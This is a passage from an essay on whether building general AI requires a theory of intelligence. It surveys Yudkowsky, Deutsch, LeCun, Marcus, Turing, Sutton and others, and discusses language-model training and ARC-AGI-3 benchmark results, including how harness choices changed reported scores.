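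Pearl's solution was to draw a diagram of what influences what and attach probabilities to it. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a thousand, independently of each other, and the alarm goes off whenever either happens and at no other time. When it goes off, the chance of a burglary is about one half. If you then learn there was an earthquake, the chance drops back to one in a thousand, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. This result follows from ordinary probability theory, without special rules.

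Pearl's work replaced many special rules with one good idea, so it supports the parable's advice to look for such ideas. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence as a whole depends on a single idea. The work concerns a fairly specific kind of reasoning, and the researchers who solved that problem still didn't have general AI.

### Neural networks, evolution and other substitutes

A year later, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turned from invented engineers to real proposals. Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it can't be what makes the network work and is nothing to celebrate. The man then suggested copying the brain. Yudkowsky compared this to trying to build a flying machine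 while knowing only that birds somehow fly. Someone who understands lift can see how a machine might fly without resembling a bird.

He goes on to list five popular plans for building AI without understanding intelligence.

| Plan | What it relies on instead of understanding | Yudkowsky's verdict in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the best neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain | Computing power | Gives no assurance that it will work |
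| Wait for the internet to become intelligent | Size and complexity | Gives no assurance that it will work |
| Enter a huge number of common-sense facts | Stored knowledge | Gives no assurance that it will work |
| Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts | A working example | Will work eventually |
| Evolve an AI by natural selection | Blind search | Will work eventually, but may need a computer the size of the Moon |

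Natural selection produced people without a theory of intelligence, so general intelligence can arise without one. Supporters of the theory-first view can't sensibly deny this. They can still claim that human engineers will need a theory in practice, because a search without understanding takes far too long. That claim could turn out to be wrong if somebody finds a faster search.

Yudkowsky's case for needing a theory first is mostly historical. Medieval alchemists memorised long lists of what acids could do and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was difficult to make, without noticing that they lacked chemistry. Chemistry later made many things easy and let people tell which goals were hopeless. He thinks AI researchers of every school had been in the alchemists' position. Supporters of neural networks listed the failures of logic-based AI but never asked how logical deductions were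 supposed to produce intelligence, because they couldn't have answered the same question about their own programs.

A commenter called Robin objected that some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can master them only by mastering those details. He added that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often such insights occur and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact insight exists and whether anyone will find it soon are separate questions. The distinction is fair, but the theory-first view is useful to engineers only if the answer to both is yes. If the insight doesn't exist, or takes five hundred years to find, a slow and ugly method could easily produce general AI first.

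### Deutsch: nobody can specify an explanation in advance

David Deutsch, a quantum physicist, reached a similar conclusion from different premises. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, he reasoned that general AI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought six decades of research had made no progress towards it. The io9 article *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises his essay as arguing that success will require a major breakthrough in our understanding of human cognition, and that scientists will have to listen to philosophers to get it.

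Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses that can be tested against evidence but not derived from it. A person who has seen ten thousand sunrises can predict the next one very accurately without ever guessing that the Earth turns. A machine that only extended patterns in its data would likewise lack an explanation, however good its predictions were.

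A programmer can't list the explanations that a general AI ought to produce, because anyone who could write the list would already have the explanations. In chess, by contrast, a programmer can define winning without knowing which moves will win. Deutsch concludes that programmers can't specify the ability to create explanations as they specify a program's other features, so they first need a theory of how minds create them. He also wants the resulting minds to have a good deal of freedom. The editor's introduction to Deutsch (2019), *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, describes the essay as a plea to let AGI make its own conjectures.

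Deutsch's argument is more precise than the parable because it identifies which step in the recipe for narrow AI should fail. That recipe starts from a task with its own measure of success, and creating explanations seems to have none. But builders may not need to measure explanation directly. Natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, yet it produced creatures that can explain things. To rule out training, Deutsch would have to show that no measure people can write down, such as success at predicting text or solving problems, could have the same side effect, and his point about specification doesn't show this.

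### LeCun and Marcus: a missing ingredient

Two prominent critics of language models are often grouped with people who hold the theory-first view, though their claims are weaker. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He thinks language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, have the wrong architecture for learning abstractions about the world.

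Video illustrates his objection. If a glass falls off a table, you can predict that it will break, but not where every splinter will land. A system that must predict every detail wastes computation on details nobody could know. LeCun would have a network learn an abstract description of the scene and then predict how that description will change. Such a predictor is a kind of world model, and the introduction to LeCun and Manyika (2026), a published dialogue, lists world models among the advances he has focused on. Supporters of language models can reply that text is already fairly abstract, and that predicting it well may require a network to learn about the things it describes.

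Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks learning systems need more built-in structure, including a way to represent rules with variables, as algebra does. One of his examples is a simple neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on even numbers, the last digit is always 0. A person given 1111 would copy it correctly, but the network outputs 1110 because it has only learned to put a 0 at the end. A built-in rule to copy *x*, whatever *x* is, would avoid the mistake. The calculators in the parable failed in a similar way, because they too were limited to the cases in their tables. It is less clear how much we can infer from a small network's failure about much larger networks with different designs and far more varied training data.

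If LeCun or Marcus is right, engineers need to add something to their systems, but they may not need a theory of how any system solves unfamiliar problems. The addition can be modest. LeCun's earlier convolutional networks, which recognise images, have a built-in assumption that a feature such as an edge can appear anywhere in a picture, and they learn most of the rest through training. Engineers might find the next ingredient by trial and error too, or from a partial theory of one ability. General AI would then still come from training a better-designed system. LeCun's and Marcus's criticisms would support the claim that general AI needs a theory first only if nobody could find the missing ingredient without the full theory.

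### What did Yudkowsky predict?

Engineers have since trained neural networks on huge amounts of text from the web, and the resulting large language models (LLMs) can do a wide range of tasks. This method looks a lot like two of the proposals that *Artificial Addition* mocked. Readers on internet forums later argued over whether Yudkowsky had predicted that such methods would fail or warned that they would be unsafe.

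Those who think he predicted failure can point to some blunt sentences. In *Artificial Addition* he wrote, "And yet somehow the clever ideas never work", and, a few lines later, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he said that copying the brain or evolution would eventually work, but he didn't say the same of neural networks on a fast computer. In another 2008 post he wrote that he was "no fan of neurons".

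His critics add that the comparison with flight is evidence against his view. The Montgolfier brothers built a hot-air balloon while wrongly believing that smoke made it rise. They had seen things float over fires, and they could build, test and try again. Inventors usually know more than the bare fact that birds fly, which would probably not be enough by itself.

His defenders quote different lines. When the man in the conversation proposed building AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky replied that even if it worked, "you wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it". He didn't say it was impossible. He wrote that the belief that one can build AI without understanding intelligence "is not necessarily false!" In the other 2008 post, he noted that neural networks had failed to produce real AI for thirty years, but added that he didn't think this fact alone supported any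 conclusion. On this reading, he was attacking bad reasons for confidence, such as a vague resemblance to the brain, and warning that an opaque AI would be dangerous even if it worked.

The quotations support both readings, because he made both claims. He clearly gave the safety warning in 2008, and the success of language models doesn't refute it. But "it won't" is a prediction about whether an idea will work, and a reader in 2007 would have come away expecting little from a program that learned by reading the web. Some defenders answer that training did need enormous amounts of data and computing power, as one would expect of a search without understanding. That is true, but companies could afford it, and nobody needed a computer the size of the Moon. A reviewer of his 2025 book reports that he has admitted he was wrong to be sceptical about neural networks.

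*The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 post by an admirer of the parable, explains well what went wrong with it. Language is not part of arithmetic, so reading about sums is a needlessly indirect way to learn to add. But language and the ability to find patterns are both part of intelligence, and people have written down much of what they know, including advice on how to reason. Learning from text is therefore a much more direct route to intelligence than to addition. The comparison with arithmetic would have held if intelligence had a simple core, simpler than language, from which all the other abilities followed. The post suggests that Yudkowsky believed something like this, and treats language models as evidence against it, though not proof.

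A system can become broadly capable through training even if some simple principle would have produced the same abilities with far fewer resources. Language models show that a system can get well beyond a table of special cases before anyone finds such a principle. They don't settle whether training can lead to general AI, which depends partly on which definition one uses.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares hold now

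In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of its online supplement, opens by granting that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, not from a deeper understanding of intelligence. They write that attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends. They no longer present a theory as a prerequisite for building capable systems, but they still think intelligence can be understood in principle, and they give four reasons.

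People who declare something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. In 1903 Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" in living things beyond physics and chemistry. Biochemistry has since explained much of what seemed to need one. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some mysteries took hundreds of years to solve, so this is a reason for patience more than for optimism about any particular date.

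Intelligence also has regularities. Human brains evolved while our ancestors were chipping stone handaxes, and people with more or less the same genes later designed nuclear reactors. If people had needed a new brain region for each invention, as a bee would need one to build dams, we might suspect that every task had its own principles. Because one kind of brain can handle so many tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares infer a common pattern that evolution exploited repeatedly. This is good evidence for something general, but the common pattern might lie mostly in how brains learn. In that case, a short theory could explain the learning process without making what a particular brain has learned any less complicated.

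Yudkowsky and Soares's third reason is that our knowledge of the brain has obvious gaps that look possible to fill. Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and everyone can explain a friend's behaviour in everyday terms, but little connects the two. Your mother can predict what you'll do better than the best formal model of a brain can, so human behaviour must have some structure that she has picked up without simulating your neurons. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words again and again. They take this as a sign that the brain is repeating a definite calculation, which scientists could eventually trace. But the calculation may be very long, so the example is better evidence that an explanation exists than that it is simple.

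The reason Yudkowsky and Soares find most convincing is that some of the work is already done. The Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule for weighing hypotheses, measures simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. By this standard, the equations of electromagnetism are a simpler explanation of a strange event than "my neighbour is a witch", though many people would think the opposite. The equations fit in a short program, while a program for a witch would have to include a whole mind. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Deep Blue, whose principles people understand completely. Both examples are real progress, but the Solomonoff prior is an ideal that nobody can run, and Deep Blue only plays chess.

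None of the four reasons implies that understanding has to come before building. Yudkowsky and Soares even allow that a particular system such as ChatGPT may have no short and complete description, because the same behaviour could come from a thousand different places inside it. They compare it to a burning log. Chemists understand fire, though nobody may ever be able to say which splinter will become the first ember to float away.

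They want a theory mainly because they think people will need one to build a superhuman AI safely. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, another page of the supplement, gives "Probably" as their short answer to whether people will ever have one. One example there is a small neural network that does addition. Researchers have worked out how it adds, but only after training had produced a working network, much as one of the confused engineers in the parable had proposed.

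## The view that general ability can be produced by training alone

The small network that does addition worked before anyone knew how it added. People who think training is enough expect the same of general AI, with a working system first and an explanation later, if ever. They claim that builders can do without a theory of intelligence, even if one exists, as long as they have a procedure that improves a system automatically and enough data and computing power to run it.

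### Turing's child machine

The idea is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how one might program a computer to pass for a person in a written conversation. He thought the program would probably need no more than about a billion binary digits, and he was writing about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work.

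He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

Turing pointed out that this resembles evolution. The machine's design corresponds to genes, a change in the design to a mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help, instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

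He also saw a problem with teaching by reward and punishment alone, because each reward or punishment conveys very little information. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher would therefore need another way to give the machine information.

Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He didn't see this ignorance as an obstacle, although in ordinary programming the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also considered giving the child machine a complete system of logic from the start, so he didn't insist that it begin with no built-in knowledge. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

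### The argument from evolution

Even supporters of the theory-first view accept that understanding intelligence isn't strictly necessary to produce it, since natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. But natural selection had a planet and billions of years to work with, so its success doesn't show that engineers could do the same with the time and resources they have.

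The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, human engineers probably can too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success suggests that the problem is fairly easy, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, engineers solve it by running artificial evolution on fast computers.

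Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain that we can't infer this just from our own existence, because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who wonders about the matter will find that it evolved on their planet, since the planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to notice.

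How damaging this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. God creates ten people in separate rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people but don't know your room number. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Someone would be in your position either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more people exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

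The objection largely disappears under the Self-Indication Assumption. Far more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily, so we should be almost certain that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. This is a strong conclusion to reach without examining any fossil evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our own ancestors' success is no evidence, but other animals can still provide some. Octopuses can remember things, communicate visually and use tools. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so evolution must have produced these abilities more than once. Crows and elephants are further examples. Humans could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect can't account for their abilities.

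The timing of evolution also supports this view. Suppose our ancestors had to get through a series of very unlikely steps, one after another, and that about four-fifths of the Earth's habitable period has now passed. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the chance that a successful planet would have completed the steps this early is roughly 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of steps. That gives 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty, so there were probably only a few. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have come in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

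This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, in a common ancestor of all these clever animals, so that step could have been a fluke. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though this may be because humans got there first and took over. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably rare because it appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period.

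A more practical problem with rerunning evolution on a computer is the computing power it would take. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The most powerful supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so even the lowest estimate was roughly a century away. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution never did. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, but they doubted it would be enough.

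The basic point still holds despite all this, since one success on one planet is enough to show that intelligence can arise without understanding. There is also moderate evidence that the problem isn't extraordinarily hard, at least once nervous systems exist. But engineers lack the resources to search as evolution did, so they need a much more efficient method.

### Learning to predict the next word

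The method behind language models is much cheaper, partly for the reason Turing gave: it traces the causes of each error. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) outlines the process. A model starts with billions of random weights, so its first outputs are useless. Training then repeats the same few steps:

1. The computer gives the network the beginning of a passage, such as "She dissolved the salt in". The network outputs a probability for every word it might put next. (In practice, the units are often pieces of words.)
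2. The computer checks which word actually came next, in this case "water", and calculates a number for the error, which engineers call the loss.
3. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. It does the same with more text, billions of times.

The loss depends on p, the probability that the network gave to the right word:

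$$L = -\ln p$$

If the network gave "water" a probability of 0.20, the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to −ln 0.25 = 1.39. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, while a probability of 0.01 would give 4.61, so the loss is large when the network treats the right word as nearly impossible. A real adjustment usually changes the probability much less than this, and the computer averages over many passages before making one.

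The rule for adjusting a weight w is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The last part is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as this weight rises, and η is a small step size. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.002. A single calculation that works backwards from the error gives the slopes for all the weights. Natural selection has no equivalent, because whether an animal leaves offspring doesn't show which of its genes to change or how.

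Text also avoids Turing's problem with "Casabianca", because it gives the computer the right answer, not just whether the network's guess was right. A pupil who could ask only yes-or-no questions would need about 16 to identify each word from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, which means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress.

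Something like general ability could come from guessing words because many different skills improve the guesses. Knowing French helps to predict the English translation that follows a French sentence, and being able to add helps to complete "17 + 26 =". Keeping track of the pieces helps with the record of a chess game, and knowing what makes people angry helps with a letter of complaint. Nobody has to list these skills or write a separate measure of success for each. The network uses one set of weights for everything, so a change that helps with many kinds of text lowers the average loss more than a change that helps with only one. This doesn't settle whether a skill learned from one kind of text helps with other tasks.

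The same loss also rewards a network for predicting people's mistakes. If most writers get a fact wrong, the wrong version is the better guess.

"Training alone" is a slight exaggeration, because people's knowledge enters in at least three places. Engineers design the network's architecture, including how it can use earlier words to predict later ones. The data contain knowledge from the people who wrote them, and engineers choose what to include. After the model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further with rewards, which may come from people who rate its answers or from programs that check its mathematics. All this takes a lot of expertise, but none of it requires a theory of intelligence.

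This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies "grow" AI. AI Frontiers explains their view by comparing training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which a gardener can do without knowing about photosynthesis. The comparison describes the result fairly, but it understates the role of the engineers, who also designed the network being trained. Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that growing AI is the only way to build it. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that the existence of ChatGPT doesn't show that intelligence has to be messy to work.

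### Sutton's bitter lesson

Some researchers think growing AI works better than designing it from an understanding of intelligence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) argues that throughout the history of AI, general methods that use ever more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in what they know about a problem. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who use a simpler method and much more computing power.

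Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding expert knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on expert knowledge. He names two such methods, search and learning.

His examples come from four fields. In chess, programs designed to capture human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on deep search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods with less built-in knowledge and more computation did better than entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the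 human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges or cylinders, but modern networks learn what to look for and have only a few built-in assumptions.

Sutton's examples are good, but chess supports his lesson less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue also depended on hand-made features. AlphaZero is a better chess example. AlphaFold is a partial exception to the lesson, since its designers built in facts about geometry and proteins. Sutton could answer that such knowledge helps only for a while, and he may be right, but that answer makes his lesson hard to test over any particular period.

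All four fields also had a clear measure of success that methods using more computation could optimize. The lesson therefore extends to general ability only if general ability has a comparable measure. Next-word prediction is the most successful candidate so far.

Sutton's second lesson bears more directly on whether a theory of intelligence is possible. He thinks the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space, objects or other people, are endlessly complex because the world is. He therefore argues that builders should stop looking for simple accounts of these contents and build in only the methods that can discover them. This leaves room for a short theory of learning itself, which Sutton doesn't dismiss. He objects to building in our discoveries partly because doing so makes the process of discovery harder to see.

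Language models fit only half of Sutton's advice. They use a general method and vast amounts of computation, but they learn largely from records of what people have already discovered. Sutton wants AI that can make discoveries as people do, rather than AI that contains our discoveries.

### Has general AI already arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks training has already produced general AI. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, he says this happened when people began to train language models on unlabelled text and then use them interactively. The models could do tasks that nobody had chosen in advance, and things that are hardly tasks, like chatting.

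He emphasizes in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text a user supplies, without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown three invented words with their plurals may be able to form the plural of a fourth. He concludes that the number of possible tasks is effectively infinite, because "a language model can do anything that can be described". It may do some of them badly. He compares the change to the arrival of general-purpose computers with ENIAC in 1945. Later computers were enormously better but still the same kind of machine, and he expects the same of later language models. He therefore finds arguments about the exact date of AGI almost absurd.

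The comparison with ENIAC shows that people will disagree about what "general" means. A general-purpose computer runs any correct program correctly, given enough time and memory, but a language model can accept a description of a task and still fail at it. Agüera y Arcas is right if "general" means that one can set the system almost any task. Hendrycks and colleagues also require the system to do most of those tasks as well as a person would, and under that definition improvements of degree are what matter.

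He also makes the bolder claim that "each narrow task contains the general task". For example, a program that reads handwriting must sometimes guess what the writer probably meant, because some scrawls are ambiguous. He thinks that with a large enough network and enough handwritten philosophy, the program would end up able to hold a philosophical conversation in handwriting. Similarly, a program that compressed pictures extremely well would have to learn to predict text, because some pictures are of newspapers. He cites findings that networks trained for different purposes seem to end up with the same internal representation. By this reasoning, he says, one could even date AGI to the first machines that learned to predict sequences, in the 1940s.

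Training on a narrow task could plausibly produce general ability when the data contain a lot of information about the world, as handwriting and photographs do, but not when the task is chess. AlphaZero became much better at chess than any human, but its training could not reward knowing French or understanding jokes, because neither would have helped it win. Even with handwriting, a program can read most letters without general ability, which would improve only the last few guesses, so it could be excellent at its job long before it became general. The claim seems best read as a statement about what a very large network could learn from enough rich data, and it doesn't mean that existing narrow systems are already general.

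### ARC-AGI-3

Language models can do many tasks that appear in their training data, so tests are more informative when they use tasks that don't. Chollet's ARC puzzles were an early attempt at such a test. According to the *Leaderboard* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, the first two versions measured passive reasoning, while the third requires a system to adapt to new interactive environments.

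ARC-AGI-3 consists of small abstract games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does, identify the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded how many actions they needed.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, it reported a score of 0.50% for the best frontier model. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Companies and journalists also quoted a score of 99.9% for Astra. The two September scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages what the model remembers.

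ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. The results below are for different amounts of reasoning before each move.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
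|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better on the lowest setting with the better memory than on the highest setting without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

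The low scores before September may partly have reflected the harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that Sol did so badly at simple puzzle games after solving what OpenAI says was a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The score tripled when OpenAI let Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

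In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score can be compared with the 62.7% only if it comes from the Standard harness. Whether the model was first is also debatable, since The Next Web had already reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

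ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes described the games as objects, positions and rules, in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. These notes are evidence that training can produce something that serves the same purpose as Marcus's built-in rules and LeCun's world models, at least in small games, although they don't show what goes on inside the network.

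ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system had this ability. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

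Another reason for caution is that the test counts the actions a player needs within a game but not the experience the player brings to it, which Chollet's definition would take into account. People also bring years of experience, though they have read far less text than a language model is trained on.

Elsewhere, Astra's progress was less even. According to The Next Web, the testing firm Artificial Analysis initially gave it the same overall score as the model it replaced. It made up facts less often but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the November model improved on its predecessor at professional work and did well on legal assignments. Mowshowitz found that model more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

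### Broad training or general ability?

A sceptic can accept these scores and still deny that the models are general. Chollet's lookup table does well on anything that resembles its stored examples, and a language model learns from so much text that a tester will struggle to think of a task that resembles none of it. The model's breadth might therefore come from the breadth of its data, which would make it more like the beaver with a thousand built-in skills than the human who can learn a new one. Some critics add that training only finds correlations, and that nobody has shown how correlations could lead to new ideas.

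The complaint about correlations concerns the training procedure, and knowing the procedure isn't enough to tell what a network has to learn to do well. If OpenAI is right that GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in mathematics, the model can't have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody had written one.

The worry about breadth is harder to answer. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private so that developers can't train on them, and Astra's success with these is good evidence against simple memorisation. But other games are public, and a company could train a model on thousands of imitations of them. That might make the model good at small abstract games without making it much better at learning in general. Greater generality could explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, but so could developers learning to prepare models for this kind of test.

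One reply is that the difference may not matter much. If a model's training covers nearly every task people care about, it can do those tasks, and an employer has no reason to mind how it learned them. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept this reply, but Chollet couldn't. The reply is also weaker for work that depends on recent events or one office's own practices, because no training set will contain them.

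A better way to separate the two explanations is to give models a new kind of test before developers can prepare for it. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test in March 2026, and nearly all the models failed it, though poor memory between moves may have contributed.

Artificial Analysis provided another in November, which Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. It put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot, which they controlled by writing code while a separate program kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for itself before facing rooms with a different layout or lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including credit for unfinished tasks, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 46. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse,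 and GPT-6.2 Astra could make it play a toy piano.

This is very different from predicting words, and it is hard to explain if the models can only repeat what they have seen. But none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The robot's fingers were the main problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms. Some of these failures may come from the controls rather than the model. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment with real robot arms, changing only the control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten.

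## The view that there is no single general intelligence

Some researchers think "general intelligence" is a loose name for a large collection of separate skills. They aren't puzzled that a language model can play a toy piano but can't load a dishwasher, because they don't expect one underlying ability to govern both tasks. The word "athletic" similarly covers both sprinting and archery, and although a coach can have a theory of sprinting, nobody looks for principles that explain all sporting success. If intelligence is like that, a theory of it has nothing to describe, and it makes no sense to ask whether engineers need the theory before they build the machine.

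### A mind made of tools

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife. They argued that natural selection produces solutions to particular problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as avoiding poison, choosing a mate and noticing cheats. Each problem has its own standard of success. Food and mates, for example, must be judged by different qualities, so an animal with only one general rule for telling success from failure would often learn the wrong thing.

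A general-purpose mechanism would have too many options to consider. If an animal can do any of ten things at each of ten steps, it has ten billion courses of action to compare. A specialised mechanism can ignore nearly all of them, because evolution has already built in what matters for the problem it solves.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Fewer than a quarter of people get this right. In another version, the rule is that only adults may drink beer. Each card has a customer's drink on one side and age on the other, and the four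 cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides found success rates of roughly 65% to 80% when breaking the rule meant taking a benefit without meeting a requirement. She concluded that people have a mechanism for catching cheats and don't just apply general logic to every problem.

Other psychologists dispute the explanation. In 1995, Dan Sperber and colleagues got similar improvements with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by making the exceptions more relevant to the people solving the puzzle. The puzzle is therefore good evidence that people don't apply logic uniformly, but weaker evidence that the mind has a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced.

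Yudkowsky and Soares's example of nuclear reactors poses the more serious difficulty, since people can design them although no ancestor needed to. In a 2002 essay, Cosmides and Tooby accepted that humans have an "improvisational intelligence" for new situations. They thought it arose from many specialised tools, together with machinery that combines the tools' results and keeps track of where each piece of information applies. This account is plausible, but it partly concedes that there is a general intelligence, because the machinery for combining results would work on many kinds of problem. A theory of that machinery would be at least part of a theory of general intelligence.

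### Accumulated content and specialised services

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, he argued that mental ability comes mostly from content, meaning a vast stock of facts, methods and habits, and much less from the general design of the mind. A modern engineer can do far more than a Stone Age hunter with much the same brain, because the engineer has inherited thousands of years of other people's discoveries. In a later post, Hanson compared "intelligence" to "betterness". We can call one thing better than another, but we don't expect a theory of betterness that would let us improve everything at once. He suspected that intelligence is similarly just an average over many mental abilities.

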